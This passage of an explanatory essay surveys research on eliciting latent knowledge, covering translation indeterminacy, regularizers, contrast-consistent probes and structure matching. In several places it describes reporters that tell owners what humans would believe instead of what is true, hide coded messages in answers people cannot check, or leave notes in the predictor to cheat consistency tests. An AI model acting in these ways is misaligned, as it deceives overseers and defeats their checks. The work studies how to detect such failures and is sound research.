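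ctrout admits that Gödelizers sound contrived, since a reporter that has worked out the teacher's answer could simply give it. ctrout suspects that a reporter might learn to build suitable dictionaries without simulating the teacher, and leaves this as a question for research. It is hard to see how that would work in a new case. Unless the reporter can somehow tell which answer the teacher would give, it cannot tell which answer to make true.

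A "second-hand simulator" is less contrived. If the predictor's network includes a model of what people believe, a dictionary can connect the teacher's sentences to that part of the network. The reporter then translates part of the predictor's state, but its answers match what people believe. This is not a permutation either, because the answers are wrong when people's beliefs are false. ctrout does not consider the problem fundamental, because not every predictor will model people.

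ctrout concludes that truth is mostly a distraction and that researchers should look for the intended dictionary. If the alternatives were all permutations, rewarding true answers would indeed never single out the intended dictionary, though the owner would not need it to. But the scrambled dictionaries that break, the Gödelizers and the second-hand simulators all give false answers in some new situations. Truth in those situations is exactly what separates them from a good reporter, and the difficulty is that nobody can score it there.

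### Extending a concept from easy cases

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post from February 2022, examines what would follow if a method were guaranteed to overcome this difficulty. The method would start from an "easy set" of cases that people always answer correctly, and find a reporter that is both conservative and helpful. A reporter is conservative if it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no". It is helpful if it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The post assumes that some simple function of the predictor's internal computation has both properties.

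Because a conservative reporter's "yes" is always right, developers could add its new "yes" answers to the training data and run the method again. In the example with six situations, four of the 16 readings that fit the training data are conservative, and three of those are also helpful. Suppose the first reporter correctly answers "yes" when the diamond is present and a tampered camera still shows it. Adding that answer to the training data leaves eight readings that fit. If a second reporter then answers "yes" when the diamond is present but the camera hides it, the two together answer "yes" whenever the diamond is present and "no" whenever it is absent.

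Sixteen readings fitted the two training answers equally well, but those answers have now led to the correct reading. The post treats the equal fit as a reason to doubt that a method for finding the correct reading can exist, but it does not formally prove that one is impossible or show that repeating the method would always succeed.

The doubt rests on the claim that people extend concepts to unfamiliar situations according to what they value. In the discussion below the post, one of its writers imagines an operation that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs all work, but it will starve because its body cannot use any food on Earth. "Has healthy organs" and "can live on ordinary food" might give the same answer for every dog in the training data but different answers for this one. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. A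 method trained only on easy answers would have to infer that mirroring matters for the dog but not for the diamond, and that moving or rotating matters for neither.

Suppose two possible settings have the same easy answers but different correct answers to some new case. A method that uses only the easy answers cannot distinguish the two settings, so a safe reporter has to answer "no" to the new case. In the vault example, this applies to all four tampered situations. The only reading that is certain to be safe gives "yes" exactly when the camera is intact and shows a diamond, which makes it conservative but not helpful.

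The reply was that this argument would also make statistical learning impossible. Someone who labels photos of cats and dogs might always have had some other distinction in mind, yet classifiers learn the right one in practice. This is a fair reason to think learning can work, but it doesn't guarantee that it will. A classifier can succeed with cats and dogs because its training favors some readings over others and the new photos resemble the old ones. The same process gives the wrong result when the training photos of wolves all have snow in them and the classifier learns to detect snow.

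The same commenter pointed out that endless improvement may achieve very little. In another example from the post, a reporter must decide whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and the easy set might contain only essays below a certain length. The reporter could improve forever by learning each time to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay, without ever classifying a harder essay. The respondent accepted that a useful guarantee might have to cover a certain percentage of the remaining cases.

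Others objected that repetition cannot create information, because someone who has already drawn every conclusion the training data support learns nothing more by treating those conclusions as new data. One of the post's writers agreed, but replied that the repeated rounds might just be steps in working out what the original data imply. It is still unclear how much information the easy answers contain.

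The discussion also covered reporters that are 99% safe instead of perfectly safe. Developers could train several on different sensors and accept a "yes" only if all of them gave it. This helps if the reporters fail independently, but a commenter pointed out that any number of 99% safe reporters can all fail in the same cases, and then combining them adds nothing. Another commenter thought the paradox arose from treating the reporter's guesses as equal to the original answers, and suggested that confidence should fall as the cases become less familiar.

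It is less clear whether values matter for ELK's central cases. A commenter argued that in many situations it is perfectly clear what it would mean for the diamond to be in the vault, even though people cannot tell whether it is. In the four tampered situations, for example, anyone who learned all the facts would know the right answer. But someone who knew every fact about the mirror-image dog might still have to decide whether to call it healthy.

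## Questions whose answer depends on how the whole sentence is read

Whether to call the mirror-image dog healthy is a question about one word in one unusual case. Quine thought translations could conflict over whole sentences on a much larger scale, and that no further fact would settle which was right. If so, two reporters could both translate the predictor's state acceptably and still give the owner opposite answers.

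### Quine's thesis about whole sentences

Suppose two linguists each write a manual for translating an unknown language into English. According to sentence-level indeterminacy, both manuals can fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet translate the same sentence into English sentences that are in no way equivalent. Bostrom (1995) explains in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that each manual works on its own, but a translator who switched between them would go wrong. Quine thought there was no fact about which manual is right.

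Permuted dictionaries cannot conflict in this way, because they give every sentence its ordinary truth conditions. Quine therefore separated the thesis about reference from the thesis about sentences. In *Pursuit of Truth* he called the thesis about sentences the serious and controversial one, because a difference over one sentence remains and is offset only by differences over other sentences.

Quine based his argument on an imagined linguist who observes speakers and asks them to agree or disagree with sentences. Kupffer (2008), in *An Unintentional Defense of the Indeterminacy of Meaning?*, quotes Quine's list of what this linguist can establish. The linguist can translate logical words such as "and" and "not", as well as observation sentences such as "There's a rabbit", which speakers judge by what is in front of them. The linguist can also recognize sentences that speakers accept whatever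 they experience, and tell when a speaker responds to two sentences in the same way. To go further, the linguist has to divide sentences into words and guess at their English equivalents. Quine thought that rival sets of guesses could fit all the behavior and still conflict over "countless sentences insusceptible of independent control".

Quine argued for the indeterminacy of translation in two ways. "Pressing from above" starts with the possibility that two conflicting physical theories could both fit every possible observation. If so, a translator who has correctly translated all of a foreign physicist's observation reports could still attribute either theory to the physicist. "Pressing from below" starts with the inscrutability of single words like "gavagai".

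*W.V. Quine and the Pursuit of Truth* notes that Quine once argued from the underdetermination of theories to the indeterminacy of translation and reference. In his 1990 book he argued in the other direction, from proxy functions to theories that fit the same evidence but differ about what exists. But proxy functions cannot by themselves produce two translation manuals that conflict over a whole sentence.

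### What critics found missing

Bostrom complains that nobody has produced two complete rival translation manuals, or a proof that such manuals must exist. The standard for an acceptable manual is also vague. Quine said that translators weigh strange beliefs against complicated grammar, but he gave no rule for how much of one to accept to avoid the other. This makes it hard to check whether two manuals both meet the standard.

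The proposed examples are unconvincing. In one, from the philosopher Massey, a speaker who seems to assert a sentence is really denying its negation. Bostrom compares this to a physics in which dropped objects fall "upward", where "upward" means downward. Another uses a geometry whose axioms stay true if "point" and "plane" are swapped. The swap works only because the axioms leave both words uninterpreted, and it does not show that someone looking at a point might be reporting a plane.

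A third example compares a theory in which space is infinite with one in which space is finite and objects shrink as they approach the edge. The two theories predict the same observations, but only the finite space has a center. Bostrom replies that a translator would also have to make sense of words like "size" in everyday conversation, and that it is not obvious a translator could do this.

Bostrom gives two replies to pressing from above. Two theories could fit the same observations but have different structures, and the way speakers state the theories might show this difference. Theoretical words might also get definite meanings from their connections with observation words. Bostrom concludes that indeterminacy comes in degrees and is probably not very high.

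Kupffer gives a short argument in support of Quine. Suppose that the only facts about meaning are the meanings of observation sentences, and that exchanging "Bachelors are unmarried men" for "Bachelors are bachelors" never changes the meaning of an observation sentence. We could then count the two sentences as synonymous or as different in meaning, consistently with those facts. This may well show that synonymy is indeterminate. But both sentences are true, so the owner would get a correct answer either way. The history of physics provides a sentence that is true on one reasonable translation and false on another.

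### Newton's word "mass"

In Newton's physics, a body's mass is the same at every speed, and it also equals the body's momentum divided by its velocity. Relativity implies that no single quantity does both. Proper mass, also called rest mass, does not change with speed. Relativistic mass equals momentum divided by velocity and grows as the body speeds up. For a body of proper mass m moving at speed v, where c is the speed of light,

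relativistic mass = m / √(1 − v²/c²).

An object with a proper mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6c has a relativistic mass of 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1.25 kg. The answer to "Is its mass above 1.1 kg?" is therefore no if "mass" means proper mass and yes if it means relativistic mass.

| Speed of the body | Proper mass | Relativistic mass | "Above 1.1 kg?" (proper) | "Above 1.1 kg?" (relativistic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
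| 300 meters per second | 1 kg | 1 kg plus half a billionth of a gram | no | no |
| 0.4c | 1 kg | 1.09 kg | no | no |
| 0.6c | 1 kg | 1.25 kg | no | yes |

The answers begin to differ at about 0.42c, far faster than anything Newton's contemporaries could weigh or time. Nothing in how they used the word "mass" favored one quantity over the other.

Hartry Field used this case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) to argue that Newton's word "mass" partially denoted both quantities and fully denoted neither. To evaluate a Newtonian's sentence, we read "mass" as one quantity throughout, then as the other. The sentence is determinately true if it is true on both readings and determinately false if it is false on both. For the body at 0.6c, "Its mass is above 0.9 kg" is determinately true and "Its mass is above 1.3 kg" is determinately false, but "Its mass is above 1.1 kg"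 is neither.

"Its mass is either above 1.1 kg or not" is still determinately true, because each candidate makes a different half of it true. So a person who insists that the answer must be "yes" or "no" is right on each candidate, but neither answer is right on both.

Newton's laws also differ in which reading of "mass" makes them true. "Mass does not change with speed" is true only if "mass" refers to proper mass, while "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true only if it refers to relativistic mass. A translator who chooses one reading therefore makes one law true and the other false, much as Quine expected differences in translating one sentence to go with differences in translating others.

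A permutation could not have this effect. It would have to assign a single stand-in to a proper mass of 1 kg, but a body with that proper mass has a relativistic mass of 1 kg at rest and 1.25 kg at 0.6c. Field's later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom that does involve a permutation. An isolated community develops complex numbers and writes "/" and "\\" for the two square roots of −1, which we call i and −i. Exchanging i and −i in any mathematical sentence preserves its truth value, so no fact settles which of them "/" names. This makes no difference to the community's mathematics, and only a sentence that mixes the two notations, such as "/ = i", lacks a determinate truth value.

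Field also distinguishes indeterminate questions from questions that nobody can answer. Physics may imply that we can never learn certain details about the inside of a black hole, but there is still a fact about them. Similarly, after an undetectable theft, the diamond is gone whether or not anyone can find out. But if a Newtonian asks whether the fast body's mass is above 1.1 kg, no further measurement would help until someone chose between the two quantities. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, think that even vague questions have a correct answer that we cannot know. Field considers this "beyond belief".

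### Jade and moonshine

Two of ctrout's examples raise a similar problem in the vault. In the first, the year is 1763, a century before anyone knew that the word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The vault holds a lump of jadeite. The predictor distinguishes the minerals and foresees that a plan will chemically transform the lump into nephrite. When the owner asks whether the jade is still in the vault, a straightforward translator answers "yes". In ctrout's story, people need jadeite specifically, though they don't know it yet.

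The second example, which ctrout admits is somewhat contrived, imagines an era when people do not distinguish moonshine from water. The owner keeps moonshine in the vault, in what everyone calls a "bottle of water", and a robber swaps it for a bottle of H₂O. The reporter has been updating its English to match the distinctions it expects people to draw later, so it says a bottle of water is still in the vault. This is true in the later English, but the owner will misunderstand it.

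Field's rule can be applied to both examples by listing what the old word might have stood for.

| Candidate for the old word | Sentence before the change | Sentence after the change |
|---|---|---|
| "jade": either mineral | true | true |
| "jade": jadeite only | true | false |
| "jade": nephrite only | false | true |
| "water": either liquid | true | true |
| "water": moonshine only | true | false |
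| "water": H₂O only | false | true |

If all three candidates for "jade" are acceptable, neither "yes" nor "no" is determinately correct after the transformation. The owner might reject the third candidate because it implies that the lump was never jade. Even then, the first two lead to different answers about the result of the plan.

One could also say that "jade" covered both minerals all along, as it does today. The reporter's "yes" is then true but leaves out something important. This reply doesn't work for the mass example, because no broader quantity includes both kinds of mass. So the jade example may show that a true answer can be unhelpful, rather than that the question had no correct answer.

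### An alert for details "beyond your ken"

ctrout suggests that a reporter should warn people when an answer depends on distinctions they have not yet drawn. For each possible answer, it would work out whether the answer is true under every possible refinement of human concepts, perhaps giving more weight to the refinements people are more likely to adopt. If the results vary little, it would answer normally. If they vary a lot, it would give the best answer in the existing language and add an alert. In the jade case it would say, "Yes, but this answer glosses over details beyond your ken."

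If we count a true result as 1 and a false one as 0, and refinements with a total weight of w make the answer true, the variance is w(1 − w). It is largest, at 0.25, when the weight is evenly divided between true and false. If a robber has taken the diamond and "The diamond is in the vault" is false on every refinement, the variance is zero and the reporter outputs "no" without an alert. An alert that fired at any variance above zero would fire whenever the sentence was neither determinately true nor determinately false under Field's rule, with the refinements as its candidates.

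A higher threshold would miss some of these cases. Suppose the reporter gives the "jadeite only" refinement a weight of 5%, because people seem unlikely to restrict the word that way. After the transformation the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so an alert set to fire at 0.1 would not fire, even though jadeite is the mineral people need. The alert fails here because the variance depends on how likely people are to draw a distinction, which is a poor guide to how much the distinction matters.

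A threshold of zero might produce constant alerts, since almost any word can be made more precise. Most imprecision is harmless, however. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) argues that nothing settles which assumptions define a scientific word, but that this rarely affects what the word refers to. "Atom", for example, might be defined by the assumptions that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemistry can separate, that each element has its own kind, and that different kinds combine in whole-number ratios. If the same things satisfy all three, it doesn't matter which assumptions belong to the definition. When different assumptions lead to different referents, as with "mass", Papineau recommends tightening the definition. An owner could ask about "proper mass" instead, but only after someone had discovered that "mass" could refer to more than one quantity.

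As the predictor improves, the owner gives up more by heeding the alert, because it fires most often where the predictor has gone beyond human expertise. An owner who approves plans despite the alerts is trusting the predictor blindly, while one who rejects every plan that triggers an alert may be left with a system no better than a team of human experts. ctrout fears this second outcome and offers no way to avoid it.

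### Asking only unambiguous questions

Christiano and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by not requiring the reporter to teach people new concepts or settle borderline cases. In what they call narrow elicitation, a question must already be meaningful to the person who asks it, and the right answer must be unambiguous to someone who understands what is happening in the world. Questions about camera tampering qualify because the facts involved are not "philosophically fraught".

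They think this has a good chance of being enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can answer the harder questions later. And if it becomes ambiguous whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong.

The recommendation for borderline cases is to ask why something looks the way it does. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, and its owner asks whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago. If the chair has stood there untouched, the answer should be "yes", even though the AI's description contains no lasting chair. If someone has replaced the chair piece by piece with identical parts, people may argue about the word "same", but it would be plainly false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

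Likewise, it may be unclear whether an object that an AI built from scratch counts as a strawberry, but it is clear whether it came from a strawberry plant. If the plant is also suspicious, the owner can ask where it came from, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

This approach works well on ctrout's examples. The owner of the moonshine can ask whether anyone has swapped the bottle, and the answer is "yes" whatever "water" means. The owner of the jade can ask whether the lump looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The answer is "no" for every candidate in the table, so the owner can reject the plan without knowing about the two minerals.

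It works less well when people have no suitable explanation to check. Christiano and colleagues imagine that Bob, asked for a random number, says "7" because tiny machines in his brain influenced a neuron. They would accept "randomness" as the reporter's explanation, since people have no better one for ordinary random choices. But if a machine in his brain made Bob say that Paris is the capital of France, it would be unambiguously wrong to report that he said so because he learned it in school.

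The reporter may therefore fail to distinguish background noise from a clever plan that works in ways people cannot understand. Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with such plans separately, by comparing many possible futures that look equally good to the person choosing. If watching one advertisement would make someone devote their life to paperclips, and watching the others would not, the future in which they watch it is an outlier. They say this idea needs much more work.

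Narrow elicitation thus removes most of the ambiguity from questions about theft and tampering, but the human simulator can still answer a clear question wrongly.

### Who decides that a question is unambiguous?

Christiano and colleagues describe the restriction in two ways that can give different results. Their definition refers to someone who understands what is happening, but the training code requires a question that "a human thinks can be answered unambiguously". In 1800, "Is its mass above 1.1 kg?" would have passed the second test, but it fails the first for a body moving at 0.6c, because someone who understood relativity would ask which mass was meant. ctrout makes the same point about "jade", a word that would not have seemed ambiguous to anyone in 1763.

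The people who write the training questions can therefore exclude only the ambiguities they recognize. Training would not expose the others. For example, the two readings of "mass" give the same answer at everyday speeds. Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out how a human judgment might be wrong. A critic might also point out hidden ambiguities, but like ctrout's alert, it would have to decide which of the many possible distinctions are worth mentioning.

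The restriction is easier to apply in their own research. They use human judgment to decide whether a model knew a better answer, and they look for cases where a training method fails so clearly that nobody would dispute it. They had found such a case for every method they considered, so they saw no need to settle the borderline cases first.

Philosophers also disagree about whether people can recognize indeterminacy in their own words. Stephen Leeds accepts that earlier scientists' terms were indeterminate but denies that it makes sense to say this of ours. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* gives a current example against this view. Physicists generally believe that some quantities in Einstein's theory of gravity make no sense at very small scales, but still use them because they have no replacement. It seems reasonable to suspect that the words for these quantities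 are indeterminate. An owner could be more cautious about a reporter's answers wherever a theory is known to break down in this way, though Newton's contemporaries had no such warning about "mass".

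## Proposed ways to rule out unwanted readings, and how they have fared in experiments

Permuted dictionaries and human simulators can both give correct answers in every case people can check, but they call for different remedies. Someone who wants to settle what "diamond" refers to must rule out the permutations. The diamond's owner, who wants correct answers even after a clever theft, can ignore the permutations but must rule out the human simulator and every other reading that fails in new situations. Philosophers mostly aimed their proposals at deviant reference and AI researchers aimed theirs at the simulator, though both have relied on causation and simplicity.

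### Causal contact and naturalness

In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) describes a detective who supposes that one person committed certain murders and stipulates that "Jack the Ripper" refers to whoever did. This works because the detective's other words already have referents. But if all our words got their referents together, from the single requirement that our whole theory of the world be true, then a consistent theory could hardly be false, as Putnam concluded. Lewis found this incredible and inferred that something else must constrain reference.

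The permutation argument keeps every truth value fixed, but here the interpretation can change truth values to suit the theory. According to *Lewis on magnetism*, Lewis's constraint is supposed to make some sentences false that would otherwise have been true. The constraint is therefore relevant not only to permutations but also to readings like the Gödelizer's, which make "The diamond is in the vault" true after a theft.

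The most popular proposed constraint is causal contact. If a word can refer only to things that helped cause people's use of it, "the diamond" cannot refer to an egg that nobody has ever come across. Putnam replied that any such proposal is "just more theory". If we add it to our other beliefs, a deviant interpretation will still make them all true by giving "causes" a deviant extension too.

Lewis answered that an interpretation has to conform to the constraint, which is different from making a statement of the constraint true. If causal contact fixes reference, it does so whatever "causes" might mean on some other interpretation. A skeptic can always ask what the words of this answer refer to, and nobody can win that exchange, but the answer may still be correct.

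Developers face a similar choice. Adding "Does 'diamond' refer to diamonds?" to the training questions would not expose reporter B, which can answer "yes" by using a permuted list for "refers to". Developers could instead inspect B's table and, whatever B answers, reject it because the entry for "the diamond" is the egg's label.

A causal constraint excludes most permutations, but whether it excludes the human simulator depends on which causal links count. In ordinary cases, the diamond affects the image and the image leads the simulator to answer "yes", so the simulator's answers are causally connected to the diamond throughout training. To exclude the simulator, the constraint would have to require a connection that does not run through the image.

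Lewis thought causal theories often work but not always, and preferred a constraint on the referents themselves. Most of the classes we could describe are arbitrary collections, but a few, such as the things with a certain electric charge, reflect real similarities in nature. Lewis called these more "eligible" as referents. A class is less eligible the longer it takes to define in terms of fundamental physical properties. For Lewis, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making our theory true and using eligible referents.

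Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, shows how this penalizes a permuted dictionary. If "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "the Taj Mahal" refers to Billy, then "runs" has to apply to the Taj Mahal exactly when Billy runs. Defining the new extension requires both the definition of running and a description of the swap. Williams compares this to choosing between two theories in physics that fit all the facts, one of which has an extra law about things that never happen. We prefer the one without the extra law because it is simpler.

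Naturalness also seems to count against the human simulator's reading. That reading, "A person who saw this footage would believe that the diamond is in the vault", requires definitions of persons, beliefs and footage as well as diamonds and vaults. So this constraint could in principle exclude both kinds of unwanted reading. It is weaker against Quine's original alternatives, since Lewis admits that undetached rabbit-parts and rabbit-stages are hardly less eligible than rabbits.

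Williams also argues that the constraint can select the wrong interpretation. If the world is complex enough and the language simple enough, some unintended interpretation may fit just as well and have a shorter definition. Words would then have determinate referents, but the wrong ones. Developers also cannot measure how far a reporter's concepts are from fundamental physics. They can measure how complicated the reporter is, but using that instead raises a similar problem.

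### Simplicity inside the machine

Developers cannot use training answers to distinguish two reporters that give the same answers, so they need other information. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) draws a related contrast between Davidson, whose imagined interpreter observes only behavior, and Lewis, whose interpreter knows everything about the speaker as a physical system. Developers are closer to Lewis's interpreter because they can inspect every number in the reporter.

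Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to use this information. Each adds a penalty R, called a regularizer, to the loss from wrong answers:

total loss = answer loss + λR,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If two reporters answer every training question correctly, training should prefer the one with the lower R.

Suppose the penalty R measures complexity. If reporter B computes A's lists and then permutes them, training can remove the extra step without changing any answer. If B just uses different numbers as labels, it may be no more complex than A, so the penalty may not remove it, but the owner still gets the same answers.

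Whether the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator can depend on the predictor. The simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, but its size doesn't depend on the predictor. The translator needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor, which can take more code as the predictor grows. Suppose a simulator takes 1,000 lines of code. A translator might take 200 lines if the predictor models rigid bodies, and 300 more for each further layer of physics between its concepts and ours. With three further layers, the translator would take 1,100 lines, more than the simulator.

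| The predictor reasons about | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| rigid bodies | 200 lines | 1,000 lines |
| molecules | 500 lines | 1,000 lines |
| atoms | 800 lines | 1,000 lines |
| fields | 1,100 lines | 1,000 lines |

In the last row, the penalty favors the simulator. The numbers are invented, and Christiano and colleagues call their physics example unrealistic, but they think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect. This resembles Williams's problem with naturalness, because in both cases the correct interpretation gets longer as what it describes gets more complex, until a wrong one is shorter.

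Penalizing computation time is more promising. The simulator must compute what a person would conclude from the footage, but the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. The translator loses this advantage if the inferences a person would make in the training cases are easy, or if it has to read a huge number of nodes. Making the cases harder does not necessarily help. If a question depends on an encrypted message, for example, neither reporter may be able to answer it. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that the translator would be faster on some set of training cases.

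Another proposal is to penalize a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late, which is close to the stricter causal constraint. The simulator needs the predicted footage, which comes at the end of the computation. A translator asked whether the diamond is still there can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes it. If the robber hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips, the simulator can't determine what a person will believe until the predictor has computed the rip.

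But a robber might tamper with the camera first and decide later whether to steal the diamond. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it may still be stolen. A reporter that stops as soon as either the truth or what people will believe can be determined would answer "yes" at that point. The penalty would favor this reporter over an honest one because it uses less of the predictor's computation.

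Another penalty applies to reporters that would work with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor and produces nonsense if they change, while a simulator works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. A simulator can avoid the penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and giving nonsense answers when it finds a different one. If the predictor is simple to describe, as a model of physical laws might be, storing the description adds little complexity.

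People could also compare a reporter's answers across cases. For example, two plans might be almost identical, except that the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably describing what people can detect. Christiano and colleagues suspected that a bad reporter could learn to appear consistent under any such check, but said their argument was "very far from watertight".

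All these counterexamples describe possible predictors and reporters. They show that a penalty does not provide the guarantee that Christiano and colleagues required, but they do not show that it would usually fail in practice.

### Rewarding reporters whose answers track the world

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited other people to propose training methods. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions.

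Several entrants wanted to reward reporters for sensitivity to what is really happening. Unlike a human simulator, a direct translator can give different answers about two situations with identical footage, so developers might reward reporters whose answers vary more when the predictor's state changes.

However, answers can vary for irrelevant reasons. Suppose 100 situations have the same footage and the diamond is gone in 50 of them. The direct translator gives 50 "yes" answers and 50 "no" answers. A reporter that answers according to whether some unrelated number in the predictor's state is odd might also give 50 of each, but be right only about half the time. In the center's counterexample, the reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after watching the footage. These proposals received honorable mentions,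 because such a reporter can be simpler and faster than a translator.

As an improvement, many entrants suggested rewarding only useful variation in the reporter's answers. Another AI would be trained to do some task with the answers, such as reconstructing the predictor's state, and the reporter would be rewarded when this succeeded. But the reporter could pass on information in a code, for instance through its choice of wording. Even if developers allow only "yes" or "no", it could hide the code in its answers to questions that people can't check. For example, it could send a message about something else by making up answers about events on the far side of the Moon, which have no effect on the vault. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to the versions that blocked the simpler codes.

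Sam Marks proposed that small changes in the world should produce small changes in the answers. Suppose that a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera in one second, then tries again in half a second, a quarter of a second and so on. At the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record it going up. A human simulator then suddenly changes its answer, although the robber has done almost the same thing as before. But it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its information as sentences, adding "not" is a small change to its state but a large change to what the state represents, so a direct translator should also change its answer abruptly.

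A permuted reporter would pass every test in this group that checks only answers. These proposals are meant to rule out the human simulator, and they leave the choice between A and B open.

### Consistency, and true and false exchanged

Logic seems to offer a test of truth that doesn't require answers from people. If "The diamond is in the vault" is true, then "The diamond is not in the vault" is false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye, Klein and colleagues, 2022) uses this relation in a method called contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input.

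They took a question and made two versions of it, one followed by "Yes" and the other by "No". The probe assigns each version a probability of being true, p₊ for the "Yes" version and p₋ for the "No" version. The loss for the question is

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second is smallest when one of them is near zero, which prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues also first subtracted the average activity for each version, so that the probe could not just detect whether the text ended in "Yes". The probe then answers "yes" if the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋ is above one half.

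A probe that exchanges true and false does equally well.

| | p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Same probe, inverted | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undecided probe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

To invert a probe, we replace each p with 1 − p. If p₊ and p₋ add up to exactly 1, this swaps them, and the loss stays the same. Otherwise, the two losses can differ slightly, but the difference is unrelated to which probe is right.

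The inverted probe gives every sentence the opposite truth value, so it is not a truth-preserving permutation. It is also much easier to detect, because one question with a known answer is enough. Conjunctions would expose it too. If the diamond is in the vault and the egg is not, the inverted probe counts "The diamond is in the vault" as false and "The diamond and the egg are in the vault" as true. These judgments conflict unless "and" means "or".

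Chalmers similarly notes that if a method only detects which concepts are active, and it finds both "kill" and "humans", the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

In tests on six models and ten sets of questions, contrast-consistent search was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues scored each probe in whichever direction was more accurate, which avoided the problem of inversion in their evaluation. The results showed that a probe can extract correct answers from a model without labeled examples, but they did not show that the probe found those answers because of consistency.

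Farquhar, Varma, Kenton and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that, for any yes-or-no feature of the question, a probe that detects it can have zero loss. Suppose the feature is whether a certain wire has a high voltage. The probe can output p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 if it does, and p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1 if it doesn't. In both cases the probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is zero, so the loss is zero.

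The theorem allows any function as a probe, and the probes used in practice are much more limited. But Farquhar and colleagues also found the problem in experiments. When they randomly added "banana" or "shed" to each text, many probes learned to detect which word had been added. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, many probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the correct answer.

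Alice's opinion is the more worrying case for the owner of the vault, because a probe for it would work like a human simulator. More logical tests would not necessarily expose such a probe, since a person with consistent beliefs can still be wrong about the diamond, and a reporter that repeats those beliefs will pass every consistency test. Permuted dictionaries also pass, so consistency tests rule out neither kind of reading, although they do rule out many careless ones.

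Later researchers returned to probes trained on questions with known answers, and tested them on other kinds of questions. They often kept the paired "Yes" and "No" versions of each question, which were useful even without the consistency loss.

### Matching structures

One could also look for the part of the predictor that is organized like the human's picture of the vault. Matching causes and effects fails when a predictor reasons backward, so *ELK Thought Dump* also proposes comparing what the two models imply about changes. The reporter must learn both to answer questions and to modify the predictor so that it reasons as if some answer were different, for example as if the camera were broken. People then ask about other things, such as the image and the diamond, and judge whether the answers form a plausible story. The reporter isn't told what has changed when it answers, so it has to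 find out from the predictor.

This excludes the simplest human simulator, which looks only at the footage and the actions. But Demski found that a reporter could use some unimportant part of the predictor to store a note about the change, then later read the note and simulate a person who had been told about the change. The Alignment Research Center gave the idea a prize and described a similar failure. If developers prefer the smallest modification that produces the required answer, they may get a short note instead of a realistic change to the predictor's account of the vault, because the note may be smaller.

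Even without cheating, matching structures may not settle what a model is about. For example, someone might mistake the unlabeled model of the solar system for a model of an atom. But rich structures have fewer accidental matches, and Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that language models have enough structure for matching to work. A language model represents each word as a point in a space with many dimensions. The distances among many such points may resemble the distances in a model of another language or of images, even though the point for "dog" does not resemble a dog.

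Suppose "diamond" is close to "ruby" and far from "egg" in an English model, while "egg" is close to "hen". Even if we know only the distances between words in a Danish model, we can look for four Danish words with the same pattern. Using thousands of words, researchers have built bilingual dictionaries this way without any translated examples. Søgaard concludes that the models have learned more than how words relate to other words in the same language.

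A random permutation of the words would usually fail this test, because it would put "diamond" close to "hen". Permutations that preserve all the distances would pass. A philosopher could also still reassign the referents of all the words in both languages without moving any points.

Søgaard calls the link between a model's words and some other representation of the world "weak" referential semantics, and the link to the world itself "strong". A weak link may not be enough for the owner, because if the other representation is a person's picture of the vault, a feature for what the person believes might match it as well as a feature for the diamond does.

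#### Maps that can match anything

A match between a network and an algorithm shows less when researchers have more freedom to choose the map between them. Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers choose a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. They then copy part of the activity from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm implies.

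Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any function, any network can be matched with any algorithm for the task under fairly mild assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so no information is lost. They also experimented with untrained language models, whose weights were random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". With a powerful enough map, the untrained models matched the algorithm in 100% of the tests.

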